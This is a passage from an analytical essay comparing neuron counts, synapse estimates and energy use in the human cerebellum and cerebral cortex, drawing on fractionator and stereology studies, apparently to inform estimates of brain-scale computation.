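Some neurons lack NeuN, so the fractionator doesn't count them as neurons. Purkinje cells, the neurons of the dentate nucleus deep inside the cerebellum, and those of the inferior olive in the brainstem all lack it, and all are important to the cerebellum. The mitral cells of the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, lack it too. The effect on the totals is small because these cells are few. Using stereology, Danish anatomists counted 28 million Purkinje cells in the average man's cerebellum, about 0.04 percent of the fractionator's count of 69 billion neurons there. They also counted 109 billion granule cells, or some 3,900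 for every Purkinje cell, almost four times the ratio in the model of locomotion mentioned earlier.

Turning tissue into a suspension also destroys its anatomy, so researchers know which region a nucleus came from only because they cut that region out beforehand. If the cut is uneven, some neurons are counted in the wrong region. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* argues that most counts lose the layers of the cortex or favour certain types of cell. These problems matter little for a division as coarse as cortex and cerebellum, which a clean cut can separate.

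The method has held up well in comparisons. Herculano-Houzel cites two independent groups that tested it against stereology and got similar results in far less time. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, describes it as validated, though Herculano-Houzel co-wrote the review. Walløe and colleagues, who use stereology instead, accept that this method can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly.

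### Where the 86 billion lie

In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009), Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues used the fractionator to count the cells in four brains from a brain bank in São Paulo. The brains came from men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, none of whom had been cognitively impaired or had died of a neurological disease. Each brain took four to six weeks to count. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells, which contradicted the textbook claim that glia, the brain's supporting cells, outnumber neurons ten to one.

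The table gives the averages by region, with densities calculated from them.

| Region | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% | 448 million |
| Cerebral cortex, including white matter | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% | 13 million |
| Rest of brain | 118 g | 8% | 0.7 billion | 0.8% | 6 million |

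A gram of cerebellum has about 34 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. Part of the difference comes from the white matter under the cortex, which adds mass but very few neurons. A gram of cerebellum still has about 17 times as many neurons as a gram of the cortex's grey matter, which makes up 42 percent of the brain's mass. The rest of the difference arises because most of the cerebellum's neurons are very small. The cerebellum has 19 percent of the brain's supporting cells, about twice its share of the brain's mass, so a shortage of these cells doesn't explain the difference.

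The figure for the rest of the brain is too low. Some of its neurons lack NeuN, and Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it had not been cut at a consistent level in the autopsies. But this region contained only 8.4 billion cells of any kind, too few to change the overall picture. Even if all of them were neurons, which is impossible in a region full of fibres and supporting cells, the cerebellum would still have 74 percent of the brain's neurons.

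### A total from four brains

The number 86 billion soon replaced 100 billion in the literature. Goriely accepts the counting method for the sake of argument but says four brains are too few to support the number. Azevedo and colleagues gave the average as 86.1 ± 8.1 billion. The 8.1 is the standard deviation, which measures how much the four brains differed from each other, though readers may mistake it for the margin of error. The uncertainty in the average is larger, because such a small sample may not be typical.

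The usual 95 percent confidence interval for an average is

m ± t × s/√n

where m is the sample's average, s its standard deviation, n the number of brains, and t a factor that grows as the sample gets smaller. With four brains, t is 3.182. The margin is therefore 3.182 × 8.12/2, or about 13 billion, and the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. The formula also assumes that neuron counts follow a bell curve in the population, which nobody can check with four men. Goriely asked the corresponding author for the individual counts and got no answer, so he worked them out from the published average, standard deviation and range: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion.

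A second set of brains gives a reason to care about a correction of this size, which he admits might otherwise be pedantic. *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia* (Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues, 2013) used the same method to study neuron loss. Its control group was five women aged 71 to 84 with no cognitive impairment, who had an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval from 61.5 to 73.1 billion. That interval barely touches the men's, and the individual counts don't overlap. The woman with the most neurons had 72.1 billion, almost 7 billion fewer than the man with the fewest.

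Goriely finds no satisfactory explanation for the difference between the men's and women's neuron counts. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291. If neuron numbers increased in proportion to brain weight, women's brains as heavy as the men's would average 78.6 billion neurons, well within the men's interval. But among the five women, the two lightest brains had the most neurons. He knows of no evidence that men and women with brains of the same weight differ systematically. Age is also unlikely to be the cause, since healthy people lose few cortical neurons as they grow old. He suspects that unidentified errors in the procedure may differ from one laboratory setup to another.

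In the Danish counts, men have about 23 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex, and women have about 19 billion. This difference, which goes with the difference in brain size, could explain much of the gap in cortical neurons between the two Brazilian groups. The Danish cerebella all came from men, so it is unknown whether the sex difference also holds in the cerebellum. Age looks like a weak explanation, because the Danish anatomists found that the neocortex loses about 10 percent of its neurons between the ages of 18 and 93, and found no overall loss in the cerebellum.

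The two Brazilian studies also handled the brains differently. Azevedo and colleagues counted both hemispheres and ground the tissue by hand, whereas Andrade-Moraes and colleagues froze the left half of each brain, ground it with a machine and doubled the result. Any of these differences might have changed the counts, but nobody can tell without processing the same brain both ways.

Lent, a senior author on both studies, replied in a letter, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He defends the fractionator's result as an improvement on the old figure of 100 billion, and answers the criticism of the sample by stressing how difficult it is to work on human brains after death. He also stresses the need for a marker that is specific to neurons and present in all of them, but he recommends using estimates of neuron numbers cautiously. The difficulty of the work is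 a good reason for the small samples, but it does not narrow the interval. Goriely is right on the arithmetic. The figure of 86 billion is the average for four men whose brains were about 100 grams heavier than the average that Walløe and colleagues give for men.

Stereology makes the total even more uncertain. The Danish anatomists found 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellum in 19 men, well above the 69 billion neurons of the Brazilian count, and an earlier study had found 101 billion. Stereological estimates for the cortex range from 19 to 26 billion. Together these give a total of 120 to 135 billion neurons, about twice the average of the five women. Walløe and colleagues consider the counts of Azevedo and colleagues normal "excluding cerebellum", but don't explain why the cerebellar counts are so far apart.

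### Why the share is firmer than the total

The cerebellum's share of neurons varies much less than the total. The five women's brains had 67.31 billion neurons, with 12.7 billion in the cortex, 0.27 billion in the hippocampus and amygdala (two structures under the temples that the researchers counted separately) and 0.60 billion in the rest of the brain outside the cerebellum. Subtracting these leaves 53.7 billion in the cerebellum, or 80 percent. Andrade-Moraes and colleagues report between 77.5 and 79.8 percent across all the elderly women in the study, including those with Alzheimer's disease.

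| Source of the counts | Cerebellum | Cortex | Rest | Cerebellar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Herrup's compilation | 70 billion | 12–15 billion | under 1 billion | about 82% |
| Azevedo and colleagues, four men | 69.0 billion | 16.3 billion | 0.7 billion | 80% |
| Andrade-Moraes and colleagues, five women | 53.7 billion | 13.0 billion, with hippocampus and amygdala | 0.6 billion | 80% |
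| Danish stereology, men | 109 billion | 23 billion | 0.7 billion, taken from Azevedo and colleagues | 82% |

A share is a ratio, so an error that affects every region equally cancels out. If a laboratory lost a fifth of the nuclei from every region, its total would be a fifth too low but the shares would be correct. In the two Brazilian studies, the women had 22 percent fewer neurons than the men in the cerebellum and about 21 percent fewer in the cortex, so the cause, whether biology or procedure, affected both regions about equally.

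An error in only one region's count would change the cerebellum's share of neurons. Combining the table's lowest count for men's cerebella with the highest estimate for the cortex, 26 billion, gives a share of 72 percent. The opposite combination, 109 billion in the cerebellum and 16.3 billion in the cortex, gives 87 percent. Across these extremes, leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the number of neurons by a factor of between 3.6 and 7.4, while each consistent set of counts gives a factor between 5 and 6. A forecaster can therefore use "about four fifths" for the share with some confidence, even though nobody knows the total number of neurons to within 20 billion.

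These are averages, and individuals may differ. In the 94 Danish brains, the neocortex had between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons. Someone with 32 billion there and a typical 69 billion in the cerebellum would have a cerebellar share of only 68 percent. Nobody has counted both regions in enough people to find out whether people with more neurons in one usually have more in the other.

The cerebellum's share of neurons is also different in infants. A newborn's neocortex already has about 20 billion neurons, roughly the adult number, but most of the cerebellum's granule cells form after birth. Walløe and colleagues cite a study that found about 6 billion granule cells in each half of the cerebellum at one month and about 38 billion at ten or eleven months. In less than a year, the cerebellum goes from having fewer neurons than the cortex to having nearly four times as many. We can't tell from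 the timing what the new neurons are for, because infants learn to control their bodies and begin to understand words in the same year.

### Other species and what a neuron count measures

The human cortex is large for a mammal's but doesn't hold an unusual share of the brain's neurons. In 15 of the 18 species that Herculano-Houzel compared, the cortex had between 13 and 28 percent of the neurons, and the human figure of 19 percent is in the middle of that range. The cortex has 41 percent in a squirrel monkey and 30 percent in an owl monkey (442 million of 1,468 million neurons, by her counts). It has only 13 percent in the agouti, a South American rodent with a brain about the size of an owl monkey's. A high share of neurons in the cortex can't be what makes an animal intelligent, because squirrel monkeys have more than twice the human share and are less intelligent than people.

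The absolute number of neurons looks like a better candidate, and the human brain has many because of how primate brains scale. In rodent species, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a tenfold increase in neurons makes the brain about 35 times heavier. In primates, the neurons stay about the same size and the brain becomes only 11 times heavier. A rodent brain of human weight would have about 12 billion neurons.

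In 2009 Herculano-Houzel used these two patterns to predict the number of neurons in an African elephant's brain. The rodent pattern gave 23 billion and the primate pattern 241 billion. She thought the lower figure more likely, because neurons are sparse in the elephant's cortex, and suggested that very large brains might have far fewer neurons than the human brain. Five years later, she and her colleagues counted the 257 billion already mentioned. The cortex was fairly close to the rodent prediction, with 5.6 billion neurons rather than 3 billion. But the cerebellum had 251 billion, twelve times the rodent prediction and well above even the primate prediction of 159 billion.

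The elephant is therefore a strong counterexample to using the total number of neurons as an index of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that intelligence depends instead on the number of neurons in the cortex. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but a third as many neurons. They suggest that the extra neurons in the cerebellum may serve specialised sensation and movement, presumably including control of the trunk. If so, an animal can devote an enormous number of neurons to moving a complicated limb, which would support leaving the cerebellum out of an estimate for a machine without limbs.

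But one species can't establish what the cerebellum does in another, and the cortical neuron count is also an imperfect measure of cognitive ability. Walløe and colleagues report 15 billion neurons in the neocortex of the harbour porpoise, whose brain weighs 413 grams. That is slightly more than the lowest count among the 94 healthy Danes. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, a study of toothed whales, reports that the long-finned pilot whale has nearly twice the human neuron count. Herculano-Houzel herself warns against using neuron numbers to compare people. The Danish counts vary more than twofold, and she argues that the number and pattern of a person's synapses are more likely to determine their abilities.

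People with dementia provide a more direct comparison, because they are of the same species. The five women with severe Alzheimer's dementia in the study by Andrade-Moraes and colleagues had an average of 67.8 billion neurons, slightly more than the healthy women. But their cortical grey matter had 8.4 billion neurons, compared with 11.8 billion in the healthy women, and their hippocampus and amygdala had fewer than half the normal number. The cerebellum has so many neurons that ordinary variation in their number can hide the loss of more than a quarter of the neurons in the cortical grey matter. The size of the loss is in dispute, because Danish stereologists found no loss of cortical neurons in severe Alzheimer's disease. Either way, counting all the neurons in the brain would not distinguish a healthy person from one with severe dementia.

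## How synapses and energy are divided

The cerebellum has four fifths of the brain's neurons, but probably less than a tenth of its synapses and about a tenth of its energy use. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human cerebellum, but its wiring is so regular that multiplying a few measured numbers gives a rough total.

### The cerebellar circuit

Most signals enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres, which are axons from the brainstem and spinal cord. They end on granule cells, each of which receives about four inputs. A granule cell's axon rises into the outermost layer of the cerebellar cortex and splits into two branches, called parallel fibres, that run in opposite directions. These fibres are very long for such a small cell. *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (Masoli, Rizza and colleagues, 2025) cites an average length of 6.6 millimetres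 in rhesus monkeys.

The parallel fibres run through the dendrites of the Purkinje cells. A fibre connects with only about half of the Purkinje cells it passes, usually at a single spine, a tiny protrusion on the dendrite. A Purkinje cell also receives a few thousand synapses from a climbing fibre, an axon from the inferior olive in the brainstem. Climbing fibres carry correction signals that change the strength of the parallel fibres' synapses. The Purkinje cell turns these inputs into spikes that inhibit neurons in the nuclei deep in the cerebellum. Those neurons pass the result on to other parts of the brain.

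Every synapse has one receiving cell, so adding up the inputs to each type of cell gives the number of synapses. Granule cells, which make up nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons, receive about 280 billion inputs. Purkinje cells are thousands of times rarer but receive far more inputs in total, so the estimate depends mainly on them.

### Estimating the cerebellum's synapses

*On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 15.4 million Purkinje cells per brain across twelve brains, compared with 28 million in the Danish count mentioned earlier. Both counts used stereology, and it is unclear why they differ by almost a factor of two.

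Anatomists estimate the number of inputs to a cell by multiplying the total length of its dendrites by the number of spines per micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). A mouse's Purkinje cell has about 5,000 micrometres of dendrite with up to 7 spines per micrometre, which gives up to about 35,000 spines. Researchers still often cite an older figure of 175,000 for rats, which was based on 17 spines per micrometre. Masoli and colleagues consider that figure six or seven times too high.

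Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, traced five human Purkinje cells from donated brains. The cells had an average of 63,645 micrometres of dendrite (over six centimetres), eleven times the length in mice. With about 6.8 spines per micrometre, a human cell has roughly 400,000 to 600,000 spines. Masoli and colleagues put the average lower, at about 360,000.

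A cell may have more inputs than spines. Busch and Hansel found that some human spines have one large head with about five swellings, each of which could be a separate synapse, and they suggest that a cell might receive up to a million inputs. That looks like an upper limit, because their averages give about 590,000 inputs per cell even if every swelling counts as one synapse and every forked spine as two.

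Other reconstructions give lower counts. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* reports 2 spines per micrometre in both species, and 7.5 times as many spines on the human cell as on the mouse cell. Masoli and colleagues also list an average of 20,000 micrometres of dendrite per cell, which at that density would hold 40,000 spines. They warn that reconstructions often miss thin dendrites, so the low counts may be partly due to missing tissue. That makes the larger figures more credible, but those come from five cells that Busch and Hansel chose because they were nearly complete.

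The human neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, according to published counts. A separate calculation from synapse density and grey matter volume gives a similar number, about 190 trillion. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012) collects densities of around 300 billion synapses per cubic centimetre in adult human cortex, which has roughly 600 cubic centimetres of grey matter.

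The cerebellum's totals in the table include the granule cells' 280 billion inputs as well as the Purkinje cells' inputs. The percentages are the cerebellum's share of the synapses in the cerebellum and neocortex combined, assuming the neocortex has 150 trillion.

| Inputs per Purkinje cell | Source of the figure | With 15.4 million Purkinje cells | With 28 million Purkinje cells |
|---|---|---|---|
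| 35,000 | Mice | 0.8 trillion (0.5%) | 1.3 trillion (0.8%) |
| 175,000 | Older figure for rats | 3.0 trillion (1.9%) | 5.2 trillion (3.3%) |
| 360,000 | Humans, Masoli and colleagues | 5.8 trillion (3.7%) | 10.4 trillion (6.5%) |
| 500,000 | Humans, middle of Busch and Hansel's range for spines | 8.0 trillion (5.1%) | 14.3 trillion (8.7%) |
| 1 million | Humans, Busch and Hansel's upper limit | 15.7 trillion (9.5%) | 28.3 trillion (15.9%) |

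The cerebellum most likely has between 4 and 9 percent of the brain's synapses, and the most generous combination of estimates gives 16 percent. This supports Carlsmith's guess that its share is small, although his reason was that each granule cell receives so few synapses. Those synapses are a minor part of the total, and the share is low because the cerebellum has so few Purkinje cells.

The calculation leaves out the smaller inhibitory neurons of the cerebellar cortex, such as stellate and basket cells. The model in *Beyond synaptic plasticity* assumes 22 stellate and basket cells for every Purkinje cell. If each received 3,000 inputs, including them would raise the total by about an eighth, much less than the uncertainty about the Purkinje cells.

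Many of the cerebellum's synapses may also transmit nothing. Recordings from rats suggested that about 85 percent of the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells are silent. If that were true in people, and every synapse in the neocortex worked, the cerebellum would have about 1 percent of the working synapses instead of 5 percent. Masoli and colleagues describe more mixed evidence from mice, in which 93 percent of the spines have a synapse but most of these synapses have weak or slow effects.

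### Building an energy budget from ions

A bottom-up energy budget estimates how much energy each of a neuron's activities uses and adds up the amounts. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) calculated budgets for grey matter in the rat's cerebral and cerebellar cortex in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. Most of the energy goes to pumps that push sodium ions back out of neurons, using one molecule of ATP for every three ions.

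For a spike, the calculation starts with the smallest amount of sodium that could produce the change in voltage. That depends on the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount. A real spike takes in more sodium than this, because potassium flows out at the same time and cancels part of the effect. An "overlap factor" allows for the extra sodium:

ATP per spike = (overlap factor × capacitance × change in voltage) ÷ (3 × charge of one sodium ion)

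A synaptic event uses energy to pump out the sodium and calcium that enter the receiving cell, and to release and recycle the chemical messenger. Sodium also leaks into neurons when they are silent, and they use energy to pump it out and maintain their resting voltage. Howarth and colleagues multiplied the energy each event uses by how often it happens, assuming 4 spikes per second in cortical neurons and 3 in granule cells, and then by the number of cells and synapses in a gram of tissue.

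The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. Earlier estimates used an overlap factor of 4, which came from the squid giant axon, but measurements in mammals gave only 1.24 for cortical neurons. This correction alone lowered the estimate for signalling in the cerebral cortex by a third, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of brain energy use, agrees that the older estimates were too high for spikes, but adds that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold the messenger.

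The estimate for signalling in the cerebellar cortex was 12.8 micromoles per gram per minute. The signalling estimates exclude housekeeping, such as making proteins, which takes 25 to 50 percent of the brain's energy, depending on the study. Including it raises the totals to 27.2 to 40.7 micromoles per gram per minute in the cerebral cortex and 17.1 to 25.6 in the cerebellar cortex. Direct measurements in rats are 33 to 50 for the cerebral cortex and 20.5 for the cerebellar cortex, so the estimates are about right.

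Multiplying the low-end rates by the regional masses given earlier (1,233 grams for the cerebral cortex and 154 grams for the cerebellum) gives about 33,500 micromoles per minute for the cortex and 2,600 for the cerebellum. The cerebellum therefore accounts for 7 percent of their combined use. Its share is the same at the high end because both rates rise by the same proportion. Rats use more energy per gram than people do, but this doesn't affect the share if the ratio between rat and human rates is the same in both regions.

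The 7 percent is probably too low. The energy budget covers only grey matter, but the cortex's 1,233 grams include the white matter underneath it, which uses much less energy. Only about 630 grams are grey matter. If white matter used a third as much energy per gram as grey matter, the cerebellum's share would be about 10 percent, and if it used none, 13 percent. These corrections go slightly too far, because the cerebellum contains some white matter too. Carlsmith's figure of less than 10 percent, which he inferred from this study, is therefore plausible but not certain.

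### Glucose per neuron

The estimate from measured glucose use is similar. Herculano-Houzel combined published rates of glucose use with her neuron counts for mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Across these species, a neuron in the cerebellum accounts for an average of 0.87 billionths of a micromole of glucose per minute. At that rate, the 69 billion neurons in the human cerebellum would use 60 micromoles per minute, or 13 percent of the 468 that the whole brain uses. The amount per neuron varied so much between species that the data are consistent with anything from 7 to 18 percent.

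The cerebellum's true share could be higher if PET scans understate its glucose use, as the oxygen measurements mentioned earlier suggest. If a gram of cerebellum used as much energy as a gram of cortical grey matter, and a gram of white matter used a third as much, the cerebellum's share would be about 16 percent, still far below four fifths.

A cortical neuron uses about 15 billionths of a micromole of glucose per minute, some 17 times as much as a cerebellar one. Herculano-Houzel describes the gap as nearly twentyfold in one place and at least tenfold in another. These figures include the glucose used by supporting cells as well as by the neuron itself. Bottom-up estimates show a similar gap. The figures in *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* imply that a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cerebral cortex, uses twelve times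 as much ATP to handle its inputs as a granule cell does.

Each granule cell uses little energy, partly because it has few inputs. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* adds that granule cell axons may be as thin as an axon can be and still carry a signal, so each spike moves little charge. The same model assumes that perhaps only 1 percent of granule cells are active at any moment. Granule cells are so numerous that together they still use 67 percent of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy in the budget by Howarth and colleagues. Each Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, but all the Purkinje cells together use only 15 percent.

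When averaged over whole brains instead of regions, however, glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species, even though the human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Herculano-Houzel concluded that neurons have a fixed energy budget, and argued that the human brain uses 20 percent of the body's energy simply because it has so many neurons.

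The whole-brain average for glucose use per neuron is stable because the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons is similar in most mammals. The average would be misleading for the elephant, whose ratio is very different. Based on that average, the elephant's 257 billion neurons would use about three times as much glucose as a person's 86 billion. Based on separate averages for the two regions, its cortex and cerebellum together would use about 300 micromoles per minute, almost exactly the same as a human's. Nobody has measured glucose use in an elephant's brain to check which estimate is right. Still, the calculation shows that a fixed average energy use per neuron doesn't justify treating a granule cell and a cortical neuron as equal units.

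### Sensory, motor and association cortex at rest

Differences within the cerebral cortex are much smaller. Karbowski lists adult human glucose use of 0.27 micromoles per gram per minute in both the frontal and the visual cortex, and 0.24 in the temporal cortex, at the side of the head. His only figures for motor areas come from young monkeys. At six or seven months, their sensorimotor cortex used 0.38 and their frontal cortex 0.39. By these figures, a gram of cortex that serves vision or movement uses about as much energy as a gram that serves planning.

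Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost*, made a finer comparison. They measured glucose use with PET in 28 healthy people at rest. They also used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure how closely the blood-oxygen signal at each point fluctuated in step with the signal around it, which they took as an index of neural activity. Putting both measures on a common scale let them calculate two quantities for each point in the brain:

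Relative power = (glucose use + activity) ÷ √2

Relative cost = (glucose use − activity) ÷ √2

A region has high relative power if it uses a lot of glucose and is very active. It has high relative cost if it uses more glucose than expected for its level of activity.

Relative power was highest in the visual areas and the default-mode network, a set of association areas that are especially active when a person has no task. Relative cost was highest in frontal and parietal association areas. The precuneus, which is part of the default-mode network, and the side of the frontal lobe used the most glucose, and both are association cortex. The sensorimotor areas used an intermediate amount. The cerebellum used little and had the lowest relative power of the ten networks.

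Wu, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative relationship between cerebrovascular network and neuronal cell types in mice*, mapped every blood vessel in the mouse brain and found them more densely packed in the primary sensory and motor areas than in association cortex. If vessel density reflects energy use, the mouse's association cortex uses less energy per unit of volume than those areas, but the human scans don't support extending this to people. Energy use therefore gives no reason to discount association cortex relative to the rest of the cortex, and the areas that a forecaster might want to leave out don't use an unusual amount of energy.

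### The cost of hard thinking

The glucose figures above are for people at rest. Hard thinking adds only about 5 percent, and *The restless brain* reports that changes in brain activity often add less. Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues made the same observation in the mid-twentieth century. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a human brain uses a little over 500 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts. An additional 5 percent is just over one watt, so an hour of hard thinking would use about one more kilocalorie than an hour of rest.

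Energy use can rise much more in one region than in the brain as a whole. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman (2022), in *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*, report that strong sensory stimulation can raise a region's glucose use by almost 50 percent. If a region that normally uses a tenth of the brain's energy uses 50 percent more, the brain's total rises by only 5 percent.

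Cognitive work may need more than 5 percent of the brain's computation, because the 5 percent is only the difference in energy use between resting awake and doing a mental task. A resting brain is already busy signalling. Glucose use in deep sleep can fall to half the waking level, so much of the energy used at rest goes to being awake. A person who starts on a mathematical problem may redirect activity that was already going on, and solving the problem may depend on that activity. The 5 percent therefore doesn't measure how much computation a machine would need to solve the problem from scratch.

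### Whether energy use measures computation

Energy would be a good measure of computation if brains used it mainly to send and process signals, and if each signal took about the same amount everywhere. The cerebral cortex comes fairly close to this. Most of the energy in its grey matter goes to signalling, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* concludes that synapses probably use the largest share. In the budget by Howarth and colleagues, spikes and synapses account for 80 percent of the cortex's signalling energy, so doubling the spike rate would raise that energy by about 80 percent. Attwell and Laughlin argued in 2001 that energy use depends strongly on the spike rate, although their budget used the squid's overlap factor and overestimated the energy each spike takes.

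Energy use also follows the number of synapses. Karbowski found that glucose use per synapse stays roughly constant as a brain develops, even when the density of synapses changes several-fold. In adults, it differed by only about 10 percent between the frontal, visual and temporal cortex. But between the ages of about 3 and 15, it rose to two or three times its usual level in the human visual and temporal cortex. It also differs between species. A synapse in a rat's visual cortex uses about five times as much glucose as one in a primate's cortex, though it seems unlikely that it does five times as much computation.

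The relationship is weaker still in the cerebellum. Maintaining resting voltages takes 54 percent of its signalling energy, compared with 20 percent in the cerebral cortex, mostly because the granule cells' long axons constantly leak sodium. Doubling the spike rate of every granule cell would raise signalling energy by only 17 percent, and doubling the Purkinje cells' rate would raise it by 8 percent. Counting only the energy for spikes and synapses lowers the cerebellum's share from 7–13 percent to 4–8 percent. That is close to its share of synapses, but both estimates are so uncertain that the agreement may be partly luck.

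A more basic objection is that a region's energy use might depend on its blood supply rather than on the work its neurons have to do. On the usual view, neurons that need more energy get more blood, both from moment to moment and as the brain grows and evolves. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman propose instead that the supply comes first. The network of capillaries, the finest blood vessels, limits how much oxygen can reach a piece of tissue, and the neurons there can be only as active as this allows. In their model, oxygen passes from the blood into the tissue at a rate of

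J = D × (P_capillary − P_tissue)

where the two P terms are the oxygen pressures in the capillaries and in the tissue, and D is proportional to the length of capillary in a given volume. The pressure in the tissue stays nearly constant, and the pressure in the capillaries cannot exceed that in the arteries. A region with few capillaries therefore has a low ceiling.

They offer two main pieces of evidence. In rats, glucose use and blood flow increase linearly with capillary density across brain regions. And in species from mice to humans, resting tissue in every region takes up about 40 percent of the oxygen that the blood delivers. They argue that there would be no reason for this fraction to be so constant if supply were plentiful and each region took what it needed.

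Herculano-Houzel and Rothman argue that the brain has little oxygen to spare, even though it leaves 60 percent of the oxygen it receives unused. A brain short of oxygen would be expected to use more of it. During stimulation, the share it uses falls below 30 percent, because blood flow increases about 2.4 times as much, proportionally, as oxygen use does. Defenders of the usual view take this as a sign of ample reserves. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman reply that the brain, unlike muscle, has no closed capillaries to open when activity rises. Faster-flowing blood gives up less of its oxygen on the way through, so flow has to rise a lot to deliver a little more. Their model predicts the relationship between blood flow and oxygen use well in rats and people, from deep sleep to intense stimulation.

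The model gives good reason to think that capillaries limit how far activity can rise for a short time, but it explains less convincingly why regions differ. Busy regions would have more capillaries whether supply limits their activity or a growing brain puts vessels where neurons use the most energy. The maps by Wu and colleagues fit the second explanation well. Across the mouse cortex, vessels were densest where there were many parvalbumin neurons, a fast-spiking type with some of the highest energy needs of any neuron. This correlation doesn't show which came first. The oxygen extraction study mentioned earlier also found that the fraction extracted varies across the human brain, which weakens one of the two main supports for the supply-limited view.

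Even if that view is right, a region's energy use still reflects how much signalling it does, because neurons use most of their energy for signalling regardless of what limits their energy use. But it would no longer follow that a region uses a lot of energy because its task requires a lot of computation. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman describe the brain's energy use as nearly a zero-sum game, in which more activity in one region leaves less for others, and they speculate that this may be why people can attend to only one thing at a time. A machine with a separate power supply for each processor would not have this limit.

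## How much of the cerebral cortex is sensory, motor or associative

Any large saving in synapses or energy has to come from the cerebral cortex, so it matters how much of the cortex serves the senses and movement. The sensory and motor share ranges from about a tenth of the cortex to about half, depending on how broadly those areas are defined. Motor cortex alone is only a few percent under either the narrow or the broad definition.

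### Where the borders lie

Estimates of the number of areas in each hemisphere of the human cortex have ranged from about 50 to about 200. Korbinian Brodmann drew the best-known map in 1909, based on how the cells looked under a microscope, and many researchers still refer to areas by his numbers.

Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016), in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, mapped the cortex using scans of 210 healthy young adults. They measured its thickness, its content of myelin (the fatty insulation around axons), its activity during seven tasks, and which places become active together at rest. An algorithm marked the lines where at least two of these properties changed sharply, and two neuroanatomists decided which lines were real borders. This gave 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. A program trained to recognise the areas then found 96.6 percent of them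 in a separate group of 210 people, so the borders are fairly reliable.

A border shows that two neighbouring areas differ, but not what each one does. To investigate their functions, Glasser and colleagues compared each area's resting activity with that of the early areas for vision, hearing, and touch and movement. They judged by eye that the areas tied mainly to one of these three groups cover less than half of the cortex. The rest differ from one another by degrees. Area MT, which textbooks describe as an area for seeing motion, was also tied to touch and movement, and many areas that looked cognitive were tied more to one sense than to the others, so there is no obvious line between sensory and association cortex.

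### Counting only the primary areas

The narrowest definition of sensory and motor cortex includes only the primary areas. These areas make up a small part of the human cortex because they have grown much less than the rest of it. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the primary areas for vision, touch and movement are about the same size in people as in chimpanzees.

The primary visual area covers just under 4 percent of the human cortex and the primary motor area about 3 percent, if both are the same size in humans as in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's primary visual cortex covers about 35 square centimetres in each hemisphere. Young, Collins and Kaas (2013), in *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates*, measured 27 square centimetres of primary motor cortex in one chimpanzee. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral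 cortex is neither one nor many*, measured 940 square centimetres of cortex in a single human hemisphere.

The figures for touch and hearing are rougher still. The primary strip for touch runs alongside the motor strip, so 3 percent is a reasonable guess for it too. The primary auditory area is smaller, probably 1 percent or less. Together, the four primary areas cover about a tenth of the cortex.

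Few neuroscientists would call all of the other nine tenths association cortex. It includes the second visual area, for example, which borders the primary one and holds another map of the same field of view.

### Counting every area that holds a map

A broader definition counts all cortex that holds an orderly map of a sense or of the body. In such a map, neighbouring points of cortex respond to neighbouring pitches, body parts or points in the field of view. Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022) looked for these maps across the whole human cortex in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*.

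Sereno and colleagues used stimuli that moved repeatedly through their whole range. For vision, people in a scanner watched a wedge rotate slowly around the centre of a wide screen. A point of cortex that represents the upper part of the view becomes active each time the wedge passes the top, and a point that represents the lower part becomes active half a turn later, so the timing of the activity shows which part of the view each point represents. For hearing, the sound swept up or down in pitch. For the body, people moved one part after another on cue, from the face to the feet or the other way round. Sereno and colleagues counted a patch of cortex as a map if it responded in time with the stimulus and different points in it responded at different times.

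One study found 117 mapped regions in each hemisphere, which together cover 47 percent of the neocortex. That agrees with the "less than half" that Glasser and colleagues reached using a different method.

The table compares the two definitions. Sereno and colleagues give the number of regions for each sense, so the last column shows how much cortex each sense would cover if all 117 regions were the same size.

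| Label | Primary areas only | Mapped regions | Share of cortex if all regions were equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
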